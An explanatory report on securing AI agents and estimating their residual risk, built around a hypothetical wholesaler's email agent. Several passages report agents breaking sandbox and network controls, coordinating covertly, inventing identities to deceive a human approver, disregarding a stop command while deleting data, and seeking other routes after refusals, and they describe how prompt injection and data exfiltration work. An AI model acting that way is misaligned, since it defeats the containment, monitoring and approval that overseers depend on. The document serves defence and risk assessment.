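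Calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses as well as an accurate count of failures. Stanford University's AI Index, drawing on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. If the use of AI doubled in that time, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by only 20%, the rate rose by 30%. Waymo likewise notes that its crashes can increase in number as its fleet grows, even while its crash rate falls.

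Nor would usage figures be enough, because most failures never become public:

reported incidents = uses × failure probability × share of failures reported

The share of incidents that get reported varies greatly. Lemkin had a large audience and described the deletion as it unfolded, while a company that loses a database in private has good reason to keep quiet. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may never learn of the mistake. Publicity can also raise the number of reports even if incidents are no more frequent, since journalists look for similar cases after a striking one. The video of a Waymo car trying to pass the police spread widely online, so the next such incident is more likely to make the news.

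Comparing two databases could in principle reveal how many cases both miss. If one database contained 30% of the cases in an independently collected second one, it would probably contain about 30% of all cases. But databases often draw on the same news stories, which increases the overlap and makes both look more complete than they are.

Incident databases are more useful as a source of tests. The shop could look up how similar agents have failed and test whether its own agent fails the same way, for example by filling the agent's context until the software condenses it.

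### Reporting duties

Legal reporting requirements can make the counts more complete. NHTSA's standing order requires companies that run automated driving systems to report crashes, including any with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. This makes Waymo's injury count much more dependable than a count based on news searches. But the order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. The closed-lane incidents entered the federal record through the separate recall system.

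Changes to the rules can also disrupt the data. NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, and Waymo (2025) had to note the change in its own release. The new form left out the crash's zip code, which researchers use to compare locations, until NHTSA restored it in September.

Reporting duties for general-purpose AI are newer and focus on severe harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of the most capable models. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would not include what happened to Lemkin's database or Yue's inbox. Neither law requires developers to publish usage counts with their incidents, so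 outsiders still won't be able to calculate a failure rate from the reports.

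## How security teams identify threats and limit harm

Security teams seldom know how likely an attack is, so they start from the damage it could do. With an AI agent, they assume that the model will eventually misbehave, either on its own or because someone makes it, and they build the rest of the system so that little harm can result. This approach suits a model with a short track record because a team can check an agent's permissions even if nobody can predict what it will do.

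Suppose a furniture wholesaler lets an agent read its email, search past correspondence and order records, and send replies to customers and suppliers.

### A threat model for the email agent

A *threat model* is a written account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and how. The wholesaler's team begins with the *assets*, the things worth protecting. Old emails contain contracts, home addresses and staff pay details. The mailbox also receives password-reset links, so anyone who can read it may be able to take over the company's other accounts. The right to send from the company's address is also an asset, because customers trust invoices sent from it.

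The team next identifies possible attackers. An outsider usually has to find a flaw in ordinary software before doing anything, but anyone who knows the email address can put text in front of this model. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's account can send it text under a trusted name. The team should also plan for harm that involves no attacker, as when the OpenClaw agent deleted its owner's emails.

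The team then draws the data flows. An email reaches the mail server, and the harness places it alongside the agent's instructions. The model reads both and requests a tool, such as a search or a reply. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

The team marks the *trust boundaries* on this diagram, the points where data passes from people the company does not control into systems that it does, such as the mail server. There is no such boundary inside the model, because the manager's instructions and the stranger's email arrive as a single sequence of tokens. Once the model has read a stranger's email, it is safest to assume that the stranger may be directing whatever the model does next, so the team should treat the model's requests to use tools as if they came from outside the company.

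Finally, the team lists the worst outcomes. The agent might send the archive to a competitor, tell customers to pay their invoices into a thief's account, or pass on a password-reset link. The list leaves out errors that are far more likely but less harmful, such as a wrong delivery date.

Checklists help the team find threats it has overlooked. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is named after six kinds of threat:

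| STRIDE category | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker poses as a known supplier |
| Tampering | A planted note in the agent's memory alters later replies |
| Repudiation | Staff and agent share an account, so nobody can prove which of them sent a message |
| Information disclosure | A reply includes another customer's contract |
| Denial of service | Thousands of long emails use up the budget for the model |
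| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gains the use of the agent's right to search and send |

STRIDE is older than language models and does not describe how attacks on them work. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, lists techniques for attacking AI systems, grouped by the attacker's goal at each stage. The wholesaler's team can use it to trace an attack in which someone learns that an agent answers the mail, sends it hidden instructions, has it collect contracts and gets them out of the company. The team can stop the theft by blocking any one of these stages.

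OWASP, a software-security non-profit, publishes lists of common weaknesses. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first and also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. One of OWASP's examples is a mailbox assistant that only needs to summarise messages but uses a plug-in that can also send them. A later OWASP list for agents adds threats such as planted memories and the misuse of people's trust in an agent.

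These lists record known threats, so a team that has worked through all of them may still have missed a new one.

### Why prompt injection may never be fully removed

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. A website may insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, usually written in SQL. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value.

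A language model predicts the next token from all the text before it, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as commands and the rest as data. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns developers not to expect a remedy like the one for SQL injection. A developer can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the model has only learned to obey the markers and can fail to do so.

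The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that holds powers on someone's behalf and that an outsider may trick into misusing them. It concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. It advises them to reduce the chance and the consequences of an attack, and to avoid using a language model where the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

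This argument is based on how current models work and does not prove that a model could never keep instructions and data apart. Even a model that did so would not fully solve the wholesaler's problem, because someone would still have to decide which outsiders may ask for what. For example, the agent should act when a customer writes "please deliver to my new address instead", although that is an instruction from an outsider. The red-teaming evidence also supports the NCSC's caution, since adaptive attackers defeated most published defences.

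### Least privilege

If an attacker might gain control of the model, the wholesaler can at least limit the damage by giving the model only the access its task requires. This practice, called *least privilege*, is the first technical control in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the American standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

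The wholesaler has to limit both whom the email agent can reply to and what it can search. If the agent may reply only to the person who wrote, an attacker could still email it with instructions to search the archive for contracts and include them in its reply. If the agent can also see only past correspondence with that person, a hijacked reply contains little that the attacker did not already have. The search limit is not enough on its own either, so the team should review the agent's permissions in combination.

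Permissions can also change with the task. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, argues that an agent's authority should match its current task rather than stay fixed at what the company granted at installation. For each message, the email agent could get a new credential that works for a few minutes and only on one customer's records, so a thief who copied it would have only minutes to use it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) likewise recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

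An agent restricted by least privilege can still misuse the permissions it needs for its work. For example, someone can persuade an agent that is allowed to quote prices to quote one that would cause severe losses.

### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak secrets to a stranger. The wholesaler's agent has all three, and removing any one would prevent this kind of theft. The agent could write drafts without sending them, see only the message in front of it, or handle only internal mail, but each restriction would make it less useful.

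Security teams can easily overlook a route by which data can leave an AI system. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak internal data without the user clicking anything. The data could leave through a web address that the product loaded automatically, so a ban on sending email would not have prevented the leak. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

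CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps all three abilities but controls how information moves between them. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send Ms Okoye the delivery date for the order in her last email:

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the order number, looks up the date and sends it to Ms Okoye.
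2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan, labelling each piece of data with its source and with the people who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, that program checks the labels against fixed rules.

Hidden text in the email cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads the email. The text could still make the other model return the number of someone else's order. The labels guard against this. If the rules allow only the customer who placed an order to see its details, the program refuses to send that order's details to Ms Okoye.

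Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in settings such as email and banking. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

"Provable" refers to the rules, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules and of the program that enforces them. CaMeL also does not stop hidden text from producing false answers, such as a false summary when the employee asks what Ms Okoye wants.

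CaMeL could reduce the agent's usefulness more for the wholesaler than it did on the benchmark, because it works best when someone states the task before the agent reads anything untrusted. An agent that answers mail unattended has to learn the task from each email. The wholesaler could write fixed plans for common requests, such as delivery dates and invoice copies, and pass everything else to staff. That would be safe, but it would give up much of the flexibility the wholesaler bought the agent for.

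### Isolation and fixed checks

Isolation limits the damage if the agent, or code it runs, gets past the other safeguards. The agent works in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from the company's other machines. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The wholesaler could create a new sandbox for every email and delete it afterwards, so text planted in one message cannot affect the next. The agencies also recommend a strict *allowlist*, which blocks every network address except the named ones, and a monitored gateway for any traffic that has to leave the sandbox. An allowlist would probably have stopped the Copilot leak if the list had left out the address that carried the data.

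Capable agents search for gaps in such arrangements, and the agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit faulty settings. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation got around controls on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Goli, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. A plan for isolating agents therefore has to cover contact between them as well as with the outside world.

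*Fixed checks* examine each action before it happens. For the email agent, an ordinary program could block a message if the recipient is not part of the conversation, if it contains bank details other than the company's own, or if the agent has already sent 50 messages that hour. Even if a persuasive email misled the model, the program would still block a message to someone outside the conversation. Goli wants such a policy layer, rather than the model's own reasoning, to make and record the decision.

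A company can use a second model to check for problems that no simple rule covers, such as a reply that promises too much. But hidden text may mislead the second model as well, so it cannot replace the fixed rules.

Fixed checks can also miss harm that builds over several steps. Goli points out that a series of permitted actions may combine into an outcome nobody intended, and that an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another route. If the wholesaler's program blocks an attachment, the agent might paste the same contract into the body of its reply. Repeated refusals should therefore trigger an alarm.

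### Proofs for the code around the model

The fixed checks are only as reliable as the code that performs them. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a certain property for all inputs, which testing cannot show. This *formal verification* used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. One of the libraries is for RISC-V chips, and its proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

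This makes it more practical to surround the model with simpler components, as Bloomfield and Rushby advise. The wholesaler might obtain a proof that its checking program never approves a recipient from outside the conversation. The proof would hold for any output from any model, so it would remain valid after model updates.

But it would not cover the content of the replies. An agent can tell a customer the wrong price without breaking any rule about recipients. A proof also covers only the stated property under the stated conditions, such as the limit on input size in the RISC-V example. If the team forgot to write a rule about bank details, proving the other rules would not protect customers from a false invoice.

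### The limits of human approval

OWASP suggests that the owner of a mailbox assistant review each message and press "send". This is a strong safeguard for an agent that writes ten replies a day. If the wholesaler's agent writes 400, checking them properly at a minute each takes nearly seven hours. At five seconds each, it takes about half an hour, but the reviewer will notice only obvious mistakes. If one draft in 2,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees one harmful draft in a working week, among 1,999 that are fine.

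TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and that experts do not always recommend human approval. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But people tend to pay less attention when they rarely have a reason to refuse.

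Reviewers can also be deceived. Goli describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the human maintainer to approve it. The wholesaler's reviewer is in an even weaker position, because a reply with a thief's bank details may look normal to someone who sees only the draft.

Approval works better when few actions require it. Anthropic found that sandboxing its coding agent cut permission requests by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox could do little harm. The wholesaler could send routine replies under the fixed checks and reserve approval for new recipients, attachments and anything about payment. The approval screen should show where each important detail came from. A warning that the account number appeared only in the incoming email would help a reviewer far more than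 the draft alone.

### Logs and a way to stop

Some attacks will get through, and a log limits how long they go unnoticed. For each action, Goli wants a record of the agent's identity, its permissions at the time, the rule that allowed the action and what the agent had read beforehand. Without the last item, the wholesaler might learn that the agent sent a contract to a stranger but not which email caused it, so the wholesaler could not search for similar emails or identify other victims. The log must also be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

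Two incidents show the difference detection makes. In the British test, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and the institute contained the incident within an hour. In the other case, on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government website and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible, didn't learn of it until September 10, twelve weeks later.

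Once someone has noticed a problem, they need a reliable way to stop the agent. OpenClaw's owner messaged it to stop, but it kept deleting. A stop mechanism therefore should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The wholesaler can revoke the agent's credentials so that the mail server rejects its requests. Goli adds that operators must also cancel queued actions. Otherwise, a hundred emails waiting in the outbox may go out after the agent has stopped.

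Stopping a model everywhere is much harder than stopping one agent. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports experts' doubts about proposed laws that would require a "kill switch". Large models run in data centres around the world. These are built to keep working when parts fail, and the developer may not control all of them. The wholesaler only needs to stop one agent, and cutting off its access to the mailbox is enough.

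### OpenAI's September 2026 incident

OpenAI had tightened its controls before the incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, it introduced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring, and paused some training for two weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

On September 20 a research model was practising a search task in training. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web and have no access to the live internet. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it looked for other ways to get an answer and found a gap in the network restrictions. Through this gap it sent questions to a public chatbot. Stan gives the sequence of events, which the table counts from the first successful question:

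| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A member of staff acknowledges the alert |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff end the training run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically but did not. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI's safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection achieved little for the next two and a half hours because the automatic stop had failed.

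The training had also correctly penalised the behaviour, but the model still did it. This is a reason to keep the containment separate from the model's training, since a penalty makes an action less likely but not impossible.

OpenAI abandoned training that model. On September 25 it also announced a halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expected to need more. The pause ended on October 1.

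OpenAI described the new containment later that month in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Finding such gaps in a planned test is better than finding them during training, but developers cannot tell from the findings how many remain.

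In November OpenAI introduced a central stop system for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how it works. Monitoring models watch the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alert or suspend the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to the control system. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request if permission has been withdrawn. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions.

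The system also *fails closed*. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system works again. A fault can therefore interrupt legitimate research, but it cannot quietly remove the protection.

The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. If the September alert had triggered the new system at once, the model would have been online for just under 13 minutes instead of 2 hours 40 minutes. Nearly all of those 13 minutes would have passed before the alert, so faster detection would now help far more than a faster stop, and even an instant stop cannot recall messages already sent.

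Japan's 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The September arrangements also included an automatic stop. Regular drills would justify more confidence in the stop than its design alone.

### Government guidance

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the October document from NIST, NSA and CISA as the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, grouped under preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies also recommend that developers have both people and AI systems attack the safeguards before relying on them. They recommend using AI attackers only where an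 action outside the agreed scope could not damage critical systems. After an incident, developers should verify and strengthen the containment before restarting the agents.

The agencies define a *control incident* as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's rules or security measures. They also want developers to track near-misses, which can reveal weak controls before any harm occurs. OpenAI's September breach appears to count as a control incident. A hijacked reply from the wholesaler's agent would not, because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden text as an instruction, but it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The wholesaler needs a record of both kinds of incident because a database limited to control incidents would leave out the attacks most likely to affect it.

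Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, 2026, covers tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks. It tells organisations to draw up a threat model, rehearse emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate the system. It warns against relying solely on written instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. The Replit agent that deleted a live database had only a written instruction to restrain it.

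The Australian guidance excludes agents in everyday use and refers readers to a companion document for those. The American practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The wholesaler can adopt most of the controls, but an offline sandbox would not work for an agent that has to correspond with strangers.

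The UK's AI Security Institute had to make a similar compromise in its own tests, because stricter isolation makes a test safer but less like a real attack. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After agents acted against real targets in a few runs, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October.

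### How many organisations check

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consultancy Accenture, surveyed about 800 leaders in 92 countries. It found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in the previous year's survey. The 64% consists of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once. A single assessment goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

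The increase is too large to be sampling error, but the respondents were not a random sample of the world's organisations, and the two surveys questioned different groups. Respondents also reported on their own organisations, and "a process" could mean anything from a form to a month of red-teaming. Accenture sells security advice, so it has an interest in the subject, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many organisations already carry out checks.

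IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which the Ponemon Institute researched and IBM sponsored, covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. In 13% of them, or about 78, the breach involved an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The group is small, and the 97% has no comparison group. If nearly all organisations lack such controls, the same figure would appear even if the controls made no difference.

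## Estimating residual risk and deciding whether to accept it

Even with every limit in place, some attacks on the wholesaler's email agent will succeed. Before the agent goes live, someone has to estimate how often that will happen and what it will cost, and decide whether the company can accept it.

### The calculation

The assessor lists the scenarios that could end in harm. For each one,

expected harm a year = attempts a year × chance that the first safeguard fails × chance that the second fails given that the first has failed × … × harm per success

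The assessor then adds the scenarios together.

Suppose the agent receives 10 hostile messages a day. The model obeys 2% of them, and the permission check, an ordinary program that examines each action before it happens, misses 5% of the harmful actions that result. That gives 10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 successes a day, or about 4 a year. Splitting them by what the attacker wants might give:

| Attacker's aim | Messages a year | Successes a year | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
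|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a contract | 3,000 | 3 | £2,000 | £6,000 |
| Send customers a thief's bank details | 600 | 0.6 | £20,000 | £12,000 |
| Obtain a password-reset link | 50 | 0.05 | £500,000 | £25,000 |
| Total | 3,650 | 3.65 | | £43,000 |

The rarest scenario makes up more than half of the total, although it would occur in only one year in 20. The assessor would therefore learn very little about it from a clean first year. The average also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A company that can afford £25,000 every year may not survive losing £500,000 once, so the assessor should report the chance of a ruinous loss separately.

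The sum should also include harm that involves no attacker, such as the cost of wrong delivery dates. The number of attempts can rise, because criminals repeat what works. One published success could increase hostile messages from 10 a day to 100.

### Safeguards that fail together

The 5% in the calculation is the chance that the check misses a harmful action *after* the model has obeyed an attacker. Teams often test each safeguard separately and multiply the failure rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

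Suppose the team tests both safeguards on 1,000 hostile messages, 40 of which come from the hijacked accounts of real suppliers. The model is more likely to follow instructions from a familiar sender. The check looks for replies to people outside the conversation, and the thief is already in it, so the check misses all 40.

| Sender | Messages | Model obeys | Check would miss | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
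| Hijacked supplier account | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Stranger | 960 | 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 50 (5%) | about 10 (1%) |

The separate tests give 2% and 5%, as before. But among the 20 messages that the model obeyed, the check misses about half. The expected number of successes is then about 37 a year instead of 4, and the expected harm rises to about £430,000 if the same applies to every scenario. (It could not exceed 73 successes a year however closely the failures were linked, because the model has to obey first.)

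A hijacked account is only one way both safeguards could fail together. A faulty update could disable both at once, and text that misleads one language model may also mislead a second one used as a checker.

To measure the second figure directly, the team would run the check on the actions that successful attacks produced, but 1,000 attacks produce only 20 of these. It takes less effort to assume that the model has obeyed and have a person or a script send harmful requests straight to the check. But this would test a case like the hijacked supplier only if whoever writes the requests thinks of it.

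### Uncertainty in the inputs

The 2% also has to come from somewhere. If the model obeyed 2 of 100 test attacks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 6%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing two successes or fewer. The expected number of successful attacks a year could be any of these:

| | Model obeys 2% | Model obeys 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Check then misses 5% | 4 | 11 |
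| Check then misses 50% | 37 | 110 |

The bound covers only attacks like those in the test. An assessor with defensible prior beliefs could use conservative Bayesian inference instead, but that would not remove the doubt about the second safeguard. In this example, the doubt about dependence matters more than the doubt about the test results, and testing more attacks on the model alone would not help settle it.

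Using an upper bound for every input is cautious, but with many inputs the estimate can become too pessimistic to be useful. The usual alternative is *Monte Carlo simulation*. The assessor gives each uncertain input a range of possible values and their probabilities. A computer then draws one value for each input, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible results instead of one number.

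### Numbers from expert judgement

Some inputs to a risk estimate have no test data. For example, nobody can measure how many criminals will take up a new kind of fraud next year because an AI model has made it easier. For these inputs, assessors ask experts, preferably in a structured way that stops the most senior or talkative person from deciding the answer. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces this approach to the Delphi method of 1963, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers without names, and revise their own over several rounds. Nuclear regulators and others who deal with severe hazards use methods based on it.

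*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The research organisation SaferAI led the project. Each model estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, given that the previous step succeeded.

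The researchers first used incident data and case studies to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty, with problems drawn from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then answered again.

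This takes a lot of work. One attack model, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that model. For the full set of attack models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists.

To combine the answers, the simulation picks one expert at a time and uses that expert's estimates for every factor. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance of success while another gives each 50%. Their overall estimates are 0.1% and 12.5%, which average 6.3%. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 30% per step and only 2.7% overall, because it leaves out the possibility that the more pessimistic expert is right about all three steps.

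The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the spread for quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

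Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they should if they respect the other experts' judgement. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Because this test only compares the experts with each other, it can't show whether they were right, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all of them might be far from the truth.

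Testing whether experts' confidence is well calibrated would require questions with known answers. An expert who claims 80% confidence in each of 50 ranges should capture the true value in about 40. *Scalable Delphi* lists a 1991 method under "performance weighting" that gives more weight to experts who do well on such questions. The SaferAI simulation weighted all experts equally.

One odd result shows how sensitive the totals are. In two of the nine models, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to *reduce* the risk. The language model had predicted that AI tools would get in some attackers' way, but it had also given narrower ranges than the baseline, and that alone lowers an average. For quantities, the researchers used a curve whose mean is

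(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

With low, most likely and high values of 10, 20 and 300, the PERT mean is 65. If the high value falls to 60, the mean falls to 25, even though the most likely value is still 20. Much of the estimated risk therefore depends on how high each estimator set the high value.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. AI has also advanced since they ran the simulations in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, given suitable tools, can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the individual steps. The exercise remains useful because two people who disagree about the total can find the factor on which they differ.

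### Safety cases

An estimate such as "11 successes a year" needs supporting reasons that other people can examine. A *safety case* sets them out as a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Careful engineers also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument could fail even if the evidence is genuine.

The wholesaler's main claim might be that hostile email leads to at most 11 harmful replies a year. It rests on three smaller ones:

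| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 hostile messages arrive a day | Three months of mail logs | The filter that counted them missed the best disguised |
| The model obeys at most 6% of them | 100 test attacks, 2 successes | Attackers find a better method, or the developer updates the model |
| The check misses at most 5% of the resulting actions | 200 forged requests, 4 missed | None of the forged requests imitated a hijacked supplier |

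The argument is the multiplication, and it has a defeater of its own if the list of routes to harm is incomplete.

The team can respond to each defeater by collecting evidence against it, changing the design or weakening the claim. It could rerun the last test with hijacked accounts and, if the check misses them, add a rule that blocks any bank details other than the company's own. If it does nothing, an accurate claim would be closer to 110 a year. Some defeaters will remain, such as the cleverer attacker, and the safety case should state them where the person who approves the release will see them.

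Without this search, a safety case easily becomes a collection of reasons for a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

### How much credit to give the model

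The wholesaler's safety case relies partly on the model's own resistance to attack. Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to rely on that resistance as little as possible. They describe a spectrum with a dependability perspective at one end and a trustworthiness perspective at the other. Under the dependability perspective, the safety case does not count on the AI behaving well, and simpler, well-understood components have to keep the system safe. Under the trustworthiness perspective, the safety case relies entirely on careful training and testing of the AI. Engineers faced a similar choice when they first put commercial software of unknown quality into critical systems.

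For the email agent, a team that takes no credit for the model's resistance assumes that the model obeys all 3,650 hostile messages a year. To limit successful attacks to 4 a year, the check could then miss only about 1 harmful action in 900. If the team takes credit for the 6% bound, the check may miss 1 in 55, and at 2% it may miss 1 in 18. A program that compares recipients with a list can probably meet the strictest of these limits for the actions it covers, but no simple program can do so for a misleading sentence about delivery dates.

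That limitation is the main reason developers count the model's alignment (training it to behave as intended) as providing some of the protection. General-purpose agents write software and advice that only another capable system, or an expert with plenty of time, could check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defence in depth that combines alignment with sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The sandbox's failure rate also depends partly on the model's behaviour, because a model that looks for gaps in its sandbox will find more of them than one that does not.

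Some claims are about the model from the start. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic also argued that this assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope, which is a bold claim because newer models have often done worse than their predecessors on particular tests.

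Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit, but they complain that people who rely on the AI's own trustworthiness often fail to assess realistically how bad the harm could be and how much confidence they would need. The important question seems to be how much risk reduction to credit to the model. A hundred well-chosen attacks can support the claim that a model obeys no more than 6% of similar ones, but not the claim that it obeys no more than one in a million. Evidence about a model also has all the weaknesses of evaluations, including models recognising the test. It is reasonable to rely on the model to reduce risk by a factor of ten or twenty and to require simpler components to provide the rest, at least for the worst outcomes.

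Where even that is impossible, Bloomfield and Rushby turn to *resilience*, the ability to recover after a failure. It suits new technologies whose users can tolerate some mistakes and learn from them.

### Rules for accepting what remains

Under British safety law, employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court decision about a mining accident, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also suggests limits. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce. A yearly risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

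Suppose a second check on the wholesaler's agent would cost £60,000 a year and halve the expected harm. If the existing safeguards fail independently, the check would save about £21,500 a year, and the wholesaler could argue that paying nearly three times as much is disproportionate. If their failures share causes, it would save about £215,000, and the wholesaler could not justify leaving it out. A rough figure is enough for ALARP when the costs and benefits are far apart, but here the answer depends on whether the safeguards fail independently, which the team has not measured. ALARP also works best where an industry has established good practice to compare with, and good practice for AI agents is still forming.

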